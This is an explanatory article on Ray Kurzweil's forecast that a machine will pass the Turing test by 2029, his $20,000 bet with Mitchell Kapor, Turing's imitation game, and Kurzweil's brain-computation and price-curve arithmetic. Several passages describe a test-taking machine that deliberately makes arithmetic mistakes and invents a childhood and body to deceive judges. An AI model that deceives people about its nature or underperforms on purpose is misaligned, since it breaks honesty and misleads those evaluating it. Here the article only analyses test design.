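# Kurzweil's 2029 prediction of human-level AI and his Turing test bet with Mitchell Kapor

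## The prediction, the two men and the Turing test

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with hidden candidates and tries to tell the machine from the humans. Kurzweil has held to the date since 1999. Newton-John (2023) quotes him, from the website Futurism, as saying that an AI will then pass "a valid Turing test and therefore achieve human levels of intelligence". In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no computer would pass by 2029. Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit organisation that promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager, and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice.

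Kurzweil's sentence uses the word "therefore" to join two claims, but a person can accept either one without the other. One is a forecast about what judges will do when they chat with a machine, which the bet will settle. The other is about what such a result would prove.

Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, made his name with machines that recognise patterns. In the 1970s his company developed the first software that could read printed text in any ordinary font, and in 1976 he presented a machine that used it to read books aloud to blind people. He later built electronic keyboards that imitated acoustic instruments. He set out his forecasts in books including *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Google hired him in 2012 to work on machine learning and language. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand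 intelligence a millionfold by 2045* gives his job title there as "principal researcher and AI visionary".

Kapor founded Lotus, the company behind the 1980s spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 (Futures Platform, *Human-like Computers By 2029?*). In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), he complained of a long pattern of over-optimism in artificial intelligence, but he directed this criticism at those who take "an extreme position", not at most computer scientists in the field.

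### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He started with the question of whether machines can think, but soon replaced it with a game, because answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would mean settling it by opinion poll.

Turing's first version of the test has no machine in it. A man and a woman sit in one room and a judge sits in another. The judge, who knows them only as X and Y, sends them written questions and must then decide which is the woman. They type their answers so that the judge can't identify them by voice. The man tries to mislead the judge. If the judge asks how long his hair is, for example, he can describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can say that she is the woman,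 but this doesn't help, since the man can type the same words.

Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing's new question was whether the judge would be wrong as often as when a man played the part. Some pages later he gave the woman's role to a man. In the version familiar today, the players' sex no longer matters, and the judge has to tell a person from a machine.

Turing's standard was therefore a comparison without a numerical threshold. To apply it literally, an experimenter would first have to run the game with people only and count how often the man fools the interrogator.

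Turing's sample questions show how wide-ranging he meant the conversation to be. One asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the reply is "I never could write poetry"), another poses a chess ending, and a third asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he argued that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. The game therefore rewarded likeness to a human being, including human weaknesses, rather than ability itself.

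Turing also believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Random guessing would be right half the time, so he was imagining a machine that judges could still identify more often than not. He presented the figure as his own belief, defended the use of conjecture in science, and never wrote that a machine that reached it would have passed a test.

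Later writers have often treated it as a pass mark anyway. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) points out that Turing set no strict threshold, and that later writers commonly count it as a pass when no more than about two thirds or 70% of judges identify the machine. Other researchers are stricter and require the machine to fool judges about half the time.

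Turing's forecast failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that by the end of the century, no entrant in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs that began in 1991, had come anywhere near his standard. Fairly obvious questions exposed every entrant as a program.

Turing specified five minutes of questioning and an "average" judge only in his forecast. For the game itself, he didn't set the length of the questioning or the skill of the judges, and he gave no guidance on choosing the human foils, the people against whom the judges compare the machine. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, called him "very specifically nonspecific" on these points. Turing also left the number of games open. These choices affect how hard the test is. In five-minute chats that Rahimov and colleagues ran, the parties exchanged about 14 messages,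 which leaves room for perhaps seven questions. A judge who knows how conversation programs fail will use those questions better than one who asks about the weather, and a foil who gives bored, one-word answers makes it easier for the machine to pass. Kurzweil's prediction therefore depends heavily on what counts as a "valid" test, and he and Kapor had to write their own rules, with interviews of two hours instead of five minutes.

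### One candidate or two

Researchers now call Turing's game a three-party test, in which the judge talks to one human and one machine and picks the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single candidate and says whether it is human or machine. Turing also mentioned this form, as the game "with the player B omitted", and likened it to an oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote.

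A two-party test, in which the judge questions one candidate, is easier for a machine to pass than a three-party test, in which the judge questions a machine and a person. With only one candidate, the judge has to compare its replies with a general idea of how people write. People who chat with strangers are often curt, evasive or odd, so almost any reply could have come from a person. A judge who says "human" whenever in doubt will also pass the machine. In a three-party test, the judge can put the same question to both candidates and compare their answers, and can't default to "human" because one of the two must be the machine. The human candidate also tries to help the judge.

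Rahimov and colleagues tried the same large language model (LLM), Llama 3.2 1B, in both settings. An LLM is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and it can write replies by making such predictions over and over. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way. Llama 3.2 1B is very small for an LLM.

In the first setting, a judge chatted in one window for two minutes, always with the machine, though the judges did not know this. In the second, a judge chatted in two windows for five minutes, one with the machine and one with a human. With no special instructions to the model, 68% of judges were right in the single chat and 93% in the side-by-side one. The researchers then instructed the model to play a human character who made typos, used slang and changed their mind. With this persona prompt, 44% of judges were right in the single chat and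 71% in the side-by-side one.

The gap is large in both cases, but the side-by-side chats were also longer, and the judge and the foil each earned a bonus if the judge chose correctly. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time and the money. The groups were also small, with 29 to 41 judges each. The experiment supports the claim that a richer test is harder to pass, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from direct comparison alone.

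One of these figures, interrogators' 71 percent accuracy after five minutes in a three-party test, is within about a point of what Turing forecast for the year 2000. A tiny model with a list of mannerisms achieved this against paid crowd workers. It is hard to see that as human-level intelligence, which is a good reason not to treat Turing's forecast as a pass mark.

### Too easy, and too hard

Critics have long said that the test is too easy because people are poor judges. Their usual example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. It picked out keywords in what a user typed and used them to respond like a psychotherapist, and some users believed that a person was answering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a cunning but unintelligent program might fool almost everybody for five minutes. It replies that ELIZA's users were not on their guard, whereas a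 judge in Turing's game knows that one of the candidates is a machine and questions them accordingly, and the machine has to withstand this questioning repeatedly. The reply is sound, but it depends on the judges' skill, so it defends a long test with skilled questioners much better than a short one with volunteers.

Some philosophers would not accept even a pass as proof that a machine thinks. Ned Block argued that a machine that merely looked up stored replies could in principle converse exactly as people do and have no intelligence at all. John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could pass by manipulating symbols it does not understand. Turing had already addressed a related objection, that only a machine with real thoughts and feelings would count. He answered that by this standard nobody could know that other people think either, and wrote that we observe a "polite convention that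 everyone thinks".

None of this affects who wins the bet, which depends on the judges' verdicts, but it does affect Kurzweil's "therefore". In the text that accompanies his rules, a computer that judges cannot reliably unmask is "considered to have demonstrated human-level intelligence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that success in a demanding test would give us a prima facie reason to think we had met with intelligence. That seems the safer reading. It is also closer to Turing's own position, since he proposed his game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think and did not claim to have answered it.

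Turing considered the opposite complaint, that the test is too hard, in his own paper. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and faulty arithmetic. In the same way, a machine might think but fail the test because it thinks very differently from us. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does succeed.

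The test is also harder for the machine because it has to lie. It must invent a childhood, a body and a last weekend, keep them consistent, and hide whatever it does better than people. The bet's rules let the human foils make up their histories too, but they can answer from their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the case of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to deceive, which a judge could identify just by asking whether it is a machine.

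Both complaints can be right, since one concerns how to interpret a pass and the other how to interpret a failure. If Kapor wins, it will mean that no machine passed for human under the agreed conditions in time, but a machine may still have been as intelligent as a person.

### Three milestones

People discussing 2029 tend to conflate three events that could happen years apart. The first is hardware parity, when a computer matches the estimated number of operations the human brain performs per second. The second is passing a conversation test, which judges decide. The third is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, broadly, the ability to do the full range of human intellectual work.

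Kurzweil himself has separated the first two steps. In a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected machines to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, once both the hardware and the software for emulating human intelligence existed. In conversation the steps can merge. In Science Friday's radio segment *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he explained the date by saying that human performance needs about a trillion calculations per second and that he had expected this to arrive in 2029. Yet he had just said that one dollar currently bought 135 billion calculations per second, which means a trillion per second cost less than eight dollars in 2024. He may have meant a trillion per second for one dollar, but that would be a prediction about price rather than about when the capability would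 arrive.

Turing's forecast illustrates the same point. He specified storage of 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. By 2000 the disk of an ordinary home computer held many times as much, but computers still could not converse as well as he had predicted.

The meaning of AGI is less clear, because Kurzweil has defined it in several ways. On Science Friday he said he had predicted that by 2029 "we'd reach the Turing test and also AGI", and described AGI as a computer that can do basically anything a human can do. ZME Science quotes a stronger definition from his 2024 interview with The Guardian, in which AGI can do everything any human can do, "but to a superior level". In the same interview he used "human-level intelligence" for AI that matches the most skilled humans in a particular domain, and he expected both by 2029. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports that elsewhere he described AGI as matching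 an expert in every field at once.

No human being meets that last standard, including the foils whom the machine must resemble to pass the Turing test. The bet settles only whether a machine passes that test. A machine could do so while falling far short of AGI in Kurzweil's stronger senses, and one that outdid experts in every field could still fail because it answered too well or would not pretend to have a body.

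## How Kurzweil got from computing power to the year 2029 (1990 to 2002)

Kurzweil initially expected computers to pass the Turing test "sometime between 2020 and 2070", as he wrote in *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. He meant that by then no reasonable person familiar with the field would doubt that computers could pass. He expected disputed claims much sooner, from the first decade of the 2000s, and thought the arguments over them would last for decades. He made up a newspaper report of one such claim, in which critics complain that the judge knew nothing about AI and had too little time.

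The chapter gives no calculation for the range. Kurzweil listed what a machine would need (advanced language understanding, a vast store of common-sense information, and subtle methods for making decisions) and guessed how long these would take. He noted that the range would make Turing's fifty-year forecast wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, and that his own forecast might be no more accurate. His later date, 2029, falls in the first fifth of the range.

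In a 1991 interview quoted in TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050*, Kurzweil credited a "gradual price/performance revolution" with making digital speech, music and images affordable. According to TIME, he originally used a chart of computing power per dollar to decide which inventions to work on. To predict from such a chart when human-level hardware would arrive, he needed to know how fast the price of computing was falling and how much computing a brain does.

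### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil had figures for both by 1999, when he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He set out the reasoning at more length in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), where he argued that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work further, so the rate of growth itself rises.

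Progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. Kurzweil claimed that when one technology levels off, a new one takes over, and he counted five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

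His evidence was a plot of the speed that $1,000 in constant dollars bought on 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 he thought it was doubling every year.

He also offered a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the power available:

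V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then let N, the amount spent on computing, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution is now a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. (Kurzweil's own algebra slips at this point. The expression he printed is an exponential of t², which grows faster than an ordinary exponential but more slowly than a double one. His equations do lead to the conclusion he drew, though.)

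The curve that he fitted to the 49 machines has the right form:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4ᵗ − 11

Here t is the number of centuries since 1900. The formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000 and about 10¹⁵ for 2020.

The fit summarises a century of data, but the model behind it has much less support. Kurzweil did not measure "world knowledge", and he assumed that it grows in step with computing. The projection also depends on a new technology arriving in time whenever an old one levels off, and four earlier transitions are only limited evidence for this. The model has no term for software, so it can only predict when machines will reach a given speed.

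### Twenty million billion operations per second

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplication. He took 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and assumed that the connections do most of the work, at about 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

That is 20 million billion. He called the figure conservatively high.

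The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on Kurzweil's decision to count one event at one connection between neurons as one calculation. The true figure is higher if the chemistry inside a neuron also matters to thought, and lower if the brain's work can be reproduced without following every connection.

Kurzweil combined the estimate with the price curve to date hardware parity, but he gave two dates in the same essay. In his list of the model's results, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing "around the year 2023". A few paragraphs later, he wrote that personal computers would reach that level by around 2020. His formula is consistent with 2023, since its value for 2020 is about 18 times too low. In his 2002 essay for the bet, he expected conventional silicon chips to supply the 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second before 2020.

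Both dates also assume that computers after 2000 would do the simple kind of calculation found in neural networks, which Kurzweil thought was at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. He estimated that this brought parity forward by about six years. Without it, his model would put parity near the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil was not very worried about errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power, because exponential growth would soon make up for them. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, it grows 1,024-fold in ten years, so an estimate a thousand times too low delays parity by only about ten years. But if each doubling takes two years, the same error delays parity by about twenty years.

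Other researchers have arrived at quite different figures. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the requirement at 10¹⁴ instructions per second (100 million MIPS) in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). That allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, compared with Kurzweil's 200,000 calculations. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron, but he was estimating what efficient programs would need to do the same job.

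In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked the more demanding question of what it would take to run a working copy of a particular brain. They estimated about 10¹⁸ operations per second if the copy needs only the pattern of neurons firing, and about 10²² if it needs their detailed electrical behaviour. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the available methods for estimating the brain's computing power. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

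The table converts these differences into years, using Kurzweil's assumption of one doubling a year.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Parity compared with Kurzweil's date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, same function | 10¹⁴ | about 8 years earlier |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | about 4 years earlier |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing patterns | 10¹⁸ | about 6 years later |
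| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | about 16 years later |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | about 19 years later |

Kurzweil's number is in the middle of the range. The lower rows matter less for passing a conversation test, which doesn't require copying a particular brain. Still, the whole range covers 27 years even on his favourable assumption about growth. His claim that errors of several orders of magnitude shift the date by "a relatively small number of years" is true of the first few rows but not of the last two.

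The price of $1,000 was also a choice. Grace (2015), in a post for the research group AI Impacts, included how much anyone is likely to pay among the things one has to know to predict when human-level hardware will arrive. At one doubling a year, a buyer with a million dollars can get that hardware ten years before a buyer with a thousand, which is why Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach human level by 2010. Moravec thought AI research would have to wait until the computing power became affordable, because he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Companies now spend far more than $20 million on a single AI system, which makes the $1,000 date less important than it looked in 2001.

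### The claim about "a trillion"

Press reports often explain 2029 with a much smaller number. Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026), a Hungarian news article, states that Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive when people could build technology capable of a trillion calculations per second. This explanation comes from Kurzweil himself, who gave it in the Science Friday interview and also in a TED talk. NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, quotes him adding in the talk, "So I estimated 2029".

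The 1999 book doesn't support this. In it, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second, which is 20,000 times a trillion, and expected an affordable computer to match it in 2019. He predicted that by 2029, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of about a thousand brains. Computers had already reached a trillion per second when the book came out. Moravec wrote that the most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 managed a few million MIPS, or a few trillion instructions per second.

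Journalists misreported the number from the start. In March 1999, the Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* gave the brain's processing power as "about 20 billion calculations per second", which was a million times too low.

DataFunTalk's *Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity, AGI, and the Future of AI* supports reading his figure as a trillion per dollar, and the other figures in his TED talk make sense only that way. He credited a recent Nvidia chip with half a trillion calculations per second, but an ordinary computer with two good graphics cards did about 10 trillion in 2009, according to *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from that year by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

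Even so, the arithmetic doesn't match the original forecast. A trillion calculations per second per dollar is 10¹⁵ for $1,000, which is one twentieth of his figure for the brain. His 2001 formula reaches 10¹⁵ in about 2020.

On Science Friday, Kurzweil compared the 135 billion calculations per second that a dollar bought in 2024 with the 0.000007 it bought in 1939, in constant dollars. That is 54 doublings in about 85 years, or one every 19 months. At that pace, a dollar would buy a trillion calculations per second around the end of 2028. So "we're right on that track" fairly describes his current chart, but it is wrong as an account of how he arrived at 2029 in 1999.

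### How the hardware forecast turned out

Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast was about three years early. On the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard benchmark, the first machine to exceed 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second was China's Tianhe-2 in June 2013.

The personal computer has fallen further behind. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, checked the forecast in its due year against an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000. The iMac ran at 11 trillion operations per second, which the blog called about a thousand times too slow (the ratio is closer to 1,800). But it was a poor choice of machine, because Apple's prices made it a bad measure of how much computing power money could buy in 2019. It was hardly faster than the computer with two graphics cards that Legg had described ten years earlier.

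Kurzweil's own figure for 2024, 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, is a better guide. At that rate, $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about 1/150 of the brain estimate he had expected $1,000 of computing to match by 2020 or 2023.

For a more recent product, the result depends heavily on which kind of operation is counted. Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at $1,999, which is close to $1,000 in 1999 money, though that price doesn't include the computer the card needs. The card performs about 105 trillion operations per second on the 32-bit numbers common in scientific and graphics programs, which is about 190 times short of 2 × 10¹⁶. Nvidia also advertises 3,352 trillion "AI operations" per second, which would make the card only six times too slow. That figure counts operations on low-precision four-bit numbers and includes multiplications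 by zero that the chip skips. It is the most favorable count available, but it is arguably closer to what Kurzweil had in mind, since his forecast assumed cheap neural-network calculations.

Hardware has now reached Kurzweil's figure for the brain, 20 million billion operations per second, but at a higher price. Nvidia rated the B200, a data-centre chip it announced in March 2024, at up to that many four-bit operations per second. The company's chief executive put the price at $30,000 to $40,000. That works out at half a trillion operations per second per dollar or slightly more, and may be where the figure in the TED talk came from.

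The personal-computer forecast was therefore at least five years too early in the version that said 2020, and much more than that if one counts ordinary arithmetic. Its main fault was assuming that the growth rate would keep rising. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his chart was not a straight line, and his forecast relied on the upward curve. In 2024 he told Science Friday that it was "an absolutely straight line". The two descriptions can't both be true of the same period, and the later one in effect abandons the part of the law that produced parity by 2023. In 2009 Legg had seen some evidence for the double exponential but thought it unlikely to last much longer. If the 2024 figure doubled every 19 months, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2035.

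A gap of this size would refute the prediction if Kurzweil had expected hardware parity in 2029, but he had expected it roughly ten years earlier.

### Why 2029 and not 2020

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and software the more important part. He never held that speed alone would make a computer intelligent, and he allowed the years between hardware parity and 2029 for developing the software.

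He saw more than one way to get it. Engineers might train large neural networks and have them read the world's books and journals, and he expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s. He found brain reverse engineering the most compelling route and used it for timing, although today's language models came about in a way closer to the first. Reverse engineering meant scanning the brain, working out how each region processes information, and reproducing the method in a machine.

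In Kurzweil's argument, researchers first need to see the brain in enough detail. In 2001 they could already examine a frozen brain slice by slice, and the resolution of scanners for living brains was improving every year. For the finest detail, Kurzweil looked to robots the size of blood cells, which would travel through the capillaries and record each connection from close by. In the 2001 essay he expected these robots around 2030. In the bet essay a year later he expected them in 20 to 25 years, or 2022 to 2027. Scanners that arrived in 2030 would be too late for a machine that has to pass the test by the end of 2029. His fallback was slicing dead brains, and he expected complete maps of the brain's neurons and connections by the century's third decade.

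Next, researchers have to turn the scans into working models. Kurzweil's main example was a program by Lloyd Watts that reproduces part of the human hearing system. It processes sound along five parallel paths, as the brain does, and can locate and identify sounds. Kurzweil also described an experiment in San Diego in which researchers connected artificial neurons to neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network behaved like a fully biological one. By 2002, he counted such models for about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.

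Even from that small proportion, exponential growth would cover the remaining regions quickly. If "several hundred" means 300, going from 24 to 300 takes fewer than four doublings, so one doubling every seven years would be enough to get there by 2029. The weakness of this calculation is that it treats the regions as interchangeable. Hearing starts with a physical signal that scientists can measure, and they can state the task involved. Nobody could state in the same way what the regions behind a conversation about a novel compute, and a judge in a Turing test will ask about subjects like that.

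Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design is simple enough to understand. A full description of one adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome that guides its growth contains only about a billion, most of them repetitive. In 2001 he estimated the useful part at about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word, and in 2002 at 23 million. The brain must therefore build its detail by repeating a much smaller set of patterns.

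This is a good argument against the idea that engineers would have to design every connection by hand, but it gives no date. A short description can still be very hard to find or understand, and the genome works only inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it. Kurzweil himself noted that contact with the world multiplies the brain's complexity by more than ten million. Most of what a person talks about comes from that contact rather than from genes.

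As the last step, Kurzweil claimed that once researchers understand a brain region's method, they can run it with about a thousandth of the computing needed to simulate all its neurons. In 2001 he attributed this idea to speculation by Moravec and others, and gave Watts's hearing model as the example. If it holds for the whole brain, the requirement drops from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹³ calculations per second. By Kurzweil's own 2024 figure, $1,000 already buys nearly seven times that. The missed hardware forecast would then not affect the 2029 date, which would depend on software alone.

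Kurzweil calculated the date of parity, and anyone who accepts his estimate of the brain's computing power and his price curve can reproduce it. Measurements also support part of his software argument, such as the resolution of scanners and the number of brain regions modelled. But he didn't estimate how quickly scans lead to understanding, or how long it takes to assemble several hundred models into a system that can talk. His figures therefore don't add up to 2029, and the date depends on his judgment that about ten years after parity would be enough to develop the software.

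### Capacity without intelligence

Critics accepted Kurzweil's hardware forecast more readily than the rest of his argument. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said many observers agreed that machines would have the necessary computing power within about twenty years, and that "What's more controversial is whether or not we will have the software." The objection is that a computer with the brain's capacity would still need a suitable program to think like a person. Someone given a modern data centre in 1970 would not have known how to make it hold a conversation.

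He replied, in essence, that understanding of the brain also grows exponentially. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, he argued more fully in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the resolution of scanning tools doubles every year, databases of brain information double at about the same rate, and working models follow soon after the data.

AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil showed software would develop fast in some sense, but never measured its progress in years or compared it with the progress of hardware. Nothing in his argument therefore establishes that software would be ready in time. I would add that twice as much data need not mean twice as much understanding, since data can accumulate without any progress in theory.

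Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves pressed this point in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), arguing that progress in understanding the brain tends to slow because each discovery reveals further complications and demands more specialised knowledge. They called this the "complexity brake". Kurzweil again used the genome in his answer. He said that the brain's design has to fit into a few tens of millions of bytes, and that the brain repeats the same modules an enormous number of times, so researchers don't have to understand each structure separately.

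Neither side had a measure of how well the brain was understood that could settle the dispute, and AI Impacts concludes that settling it would take better measures of progress in neuroscience and of its relevance to software. In 2002, Kapor instead doubted that a machine could learn what it needs for the test without a human body and a human life, however well its builders understood the brain.

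## The 2002 bet: Kapor's case and Kurzweil's reply

Kapor stated his doubts as a formal prediction: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), the public record of the wager, lists him as the predictor and Kurzweil as the challenger, with $20,000 at stake. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online and which The Daily Dot notes he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

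Long Bets was a new offshoot of the Long Now Foundation. Stewart Brand, who created the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, started it to make people answer for their forecasts. In Wired's launch article, *Wanna Bet?*, Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002) listed the terms. A bet must run for at least two years, at even odds, and have a clear winner. Each bettor must pay at least $1,000 at the start and publish an argument. Long Bets invests the money and keeps half of the growth to cover its costs.

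Kurzweil described the Turing test wager in its rules as the intended "inaugural long term bet", and Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) calls it the first on the site. Kapor's and Kurzweil's essays appeared on 9 April 2002, the same week Brand and Kelly presented the project at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco.

Press reports from that year differ on the details. Baer and colleagues put the stake at $10,000, which was one man's share. In a New York Times article also called *Wanna Bet?*, Harmon (2002) reported $10,000 from Kapor and $20,000 in total, the site's largest bet at the time. In the Oakland Tribune article *Charities sure winners from nonprofit's long shots*, William Brand (2002) reversed the sides, writing that Kapor proposed that a computer would fool a human panel.

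The size of the stake is a poor guide to how confident either man was. Before the essays came out, the computer scientist Hal Finney wrote in a mailing-list post, *Long Bets Foundation* (2002), that two people's willingness to bet at even odds gives little information about the likelihood of the outcome. Each man only had to think his own side more likely than not. Neither gets his money back even if he wins, and both could deduct it from their taxes as a gift to charity.

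The essays are better evidence of what Kapor and Kurzweil believed. They may also affect who runs the bet's test. Each man has a seat on the committee that will run it, and if either is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation must look for a substitute who represents the views in his essay.

### A judge who may ask about anything

Kapor began his case in *Why I Think I Will Win* by pointing out that the judge may bring up art, science, personal history or social relationships, and may ask the candidate to connect one with another through an unusual analogy. He thought nobody could foresee when a machine would manage this, or whether one ever would.

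Kapor granted that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission test, or win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He thought both depend on storing and recalling facts, while conversation also requires imagination. IBM's Watson program therefore did not contradict his argument when it beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011. He also suspected that optimists about AI underestimated the difficulty of the task because they underrated people.

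Kapor's main argument is that computers cannot have human experiences because they have no bodies, senses, feelings or awareness. Without those experiences, he argues, a computer "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it".

Kapor argued that a machine without human experiences could not pass the test, a stronger claim than he needed for a bet with a deadline. Elsewhere in the essay, he accepted that computers might show creativity and claimed only that a pass was too unlikely to believe in. If the stronger claim is true, more time would not help Kurzweil unless machines came to have human experiences.

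Kurzweil welcomed the breadth of the test because he thought it made a pass meaningful. He disputed the rest of Kapor's case, arguing that machines would come to have something like human experience and that the judges would in any case see only how a machine performs.

### Bodies, feelings and consciousness

Kapor named four human features that he thought a computer lacked. People have bodies, which shape their lives. They constantly interact with their surroundings as they think. They have emotions, which he considered at least as basic as reasoning. They are also conscious, able to reflect on themselves and open to what he called the spiritual or "transpersonal".

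Kurzweil (2002) answered the argument about bodies and surroundings in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, saying that machines will have bodies too, both real and virtual. In his main essay on the Long Bets page, he argued that simulating a body is easier than simulating a brain. He also expected that by 2029 people would spend much of their time in virtual worlds that engage all the senses, so a virtual body would do just as well.

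The forecast about conversation therefore depends partly on a forecast about virtual reality. A simulated body also helps only if what happens to it resembles what happens to a person. A machine that has walked around a virtual room may still have nothing to draw on when a judge asks what it is like to have a fever.

Kurzweil agreed with Kapor that emotion is important, and called responding to it the most complex thing people do. But he saw emotion as a function of the brain, so he expected brain reverse engineering to cover it eventually. Kapor had objected that emotion also depends on the endocrine system, the glands that release hormones, and that scientists knew almost nothing about how closely the brain works with these glands. Kurzweil replied that the endocrine system is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information. He may well have been right about the information,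 but a simple signal can have a large effect.

Kurzweil distinguished two questions about consciousness that Kapor had conflated. The first is whether a machine can perform as a conscious being does, for example by reflecting on itself. Kurzweil thought it could, by building a model of itself and of its relations with others. The second is whether the machine has any inner experience, which Kurzweil held no objective test could settle without philosophical assumptions. He expected people to treat such machines as conscious anyway, since the machines "will get mad at us if we don't", but called this a political prediction, not a philosophical one.

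Kurzweil's distinction is the right one for the bet, because the judges read text and vote. If a machine that feels nothing can write about grief as convincingly as a widow, its lack of feeling doesn't hurt Kurzweil's side of the bet. Kapor's points about bodies, feelings and consciousness help him only if the missing experience changes the machine's writing enough for a judge to notice.

People can sometimes answer convincingly about experiences they have never had. In Turing's original game, a man had to answer questions as if he were a woman, and the game would be pointless if he never succeeded. People who are blind from birth learn from others that the sky is blue and that an embarrassed face turns red. These examples only partly answer Kapor, because they involve human beings who share most of the experience in question, while a computer in 2002 shared none of it.

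### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Kapor used the idea of tacit knowledge to explain how the missing experience would show. People gain this knowledge through experience and cannot fully put it into words, such as knowing how to keep a bicycle upright.

Kurzweil expected that once a machine had mastered basic language, it would educate itself by reading all human literature and millions of websites. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning is "a layer on top of that". He argued that people never write down most of what experience teaches them, especially about their bodies, perceptions and feelings, so a machine could read a whole library and still lack that knowledge. Kapor compared such a machine to a savant, a person with an extraordinary ability in one area and severe limitations in others, and thought a judge would recognise it just as easily.

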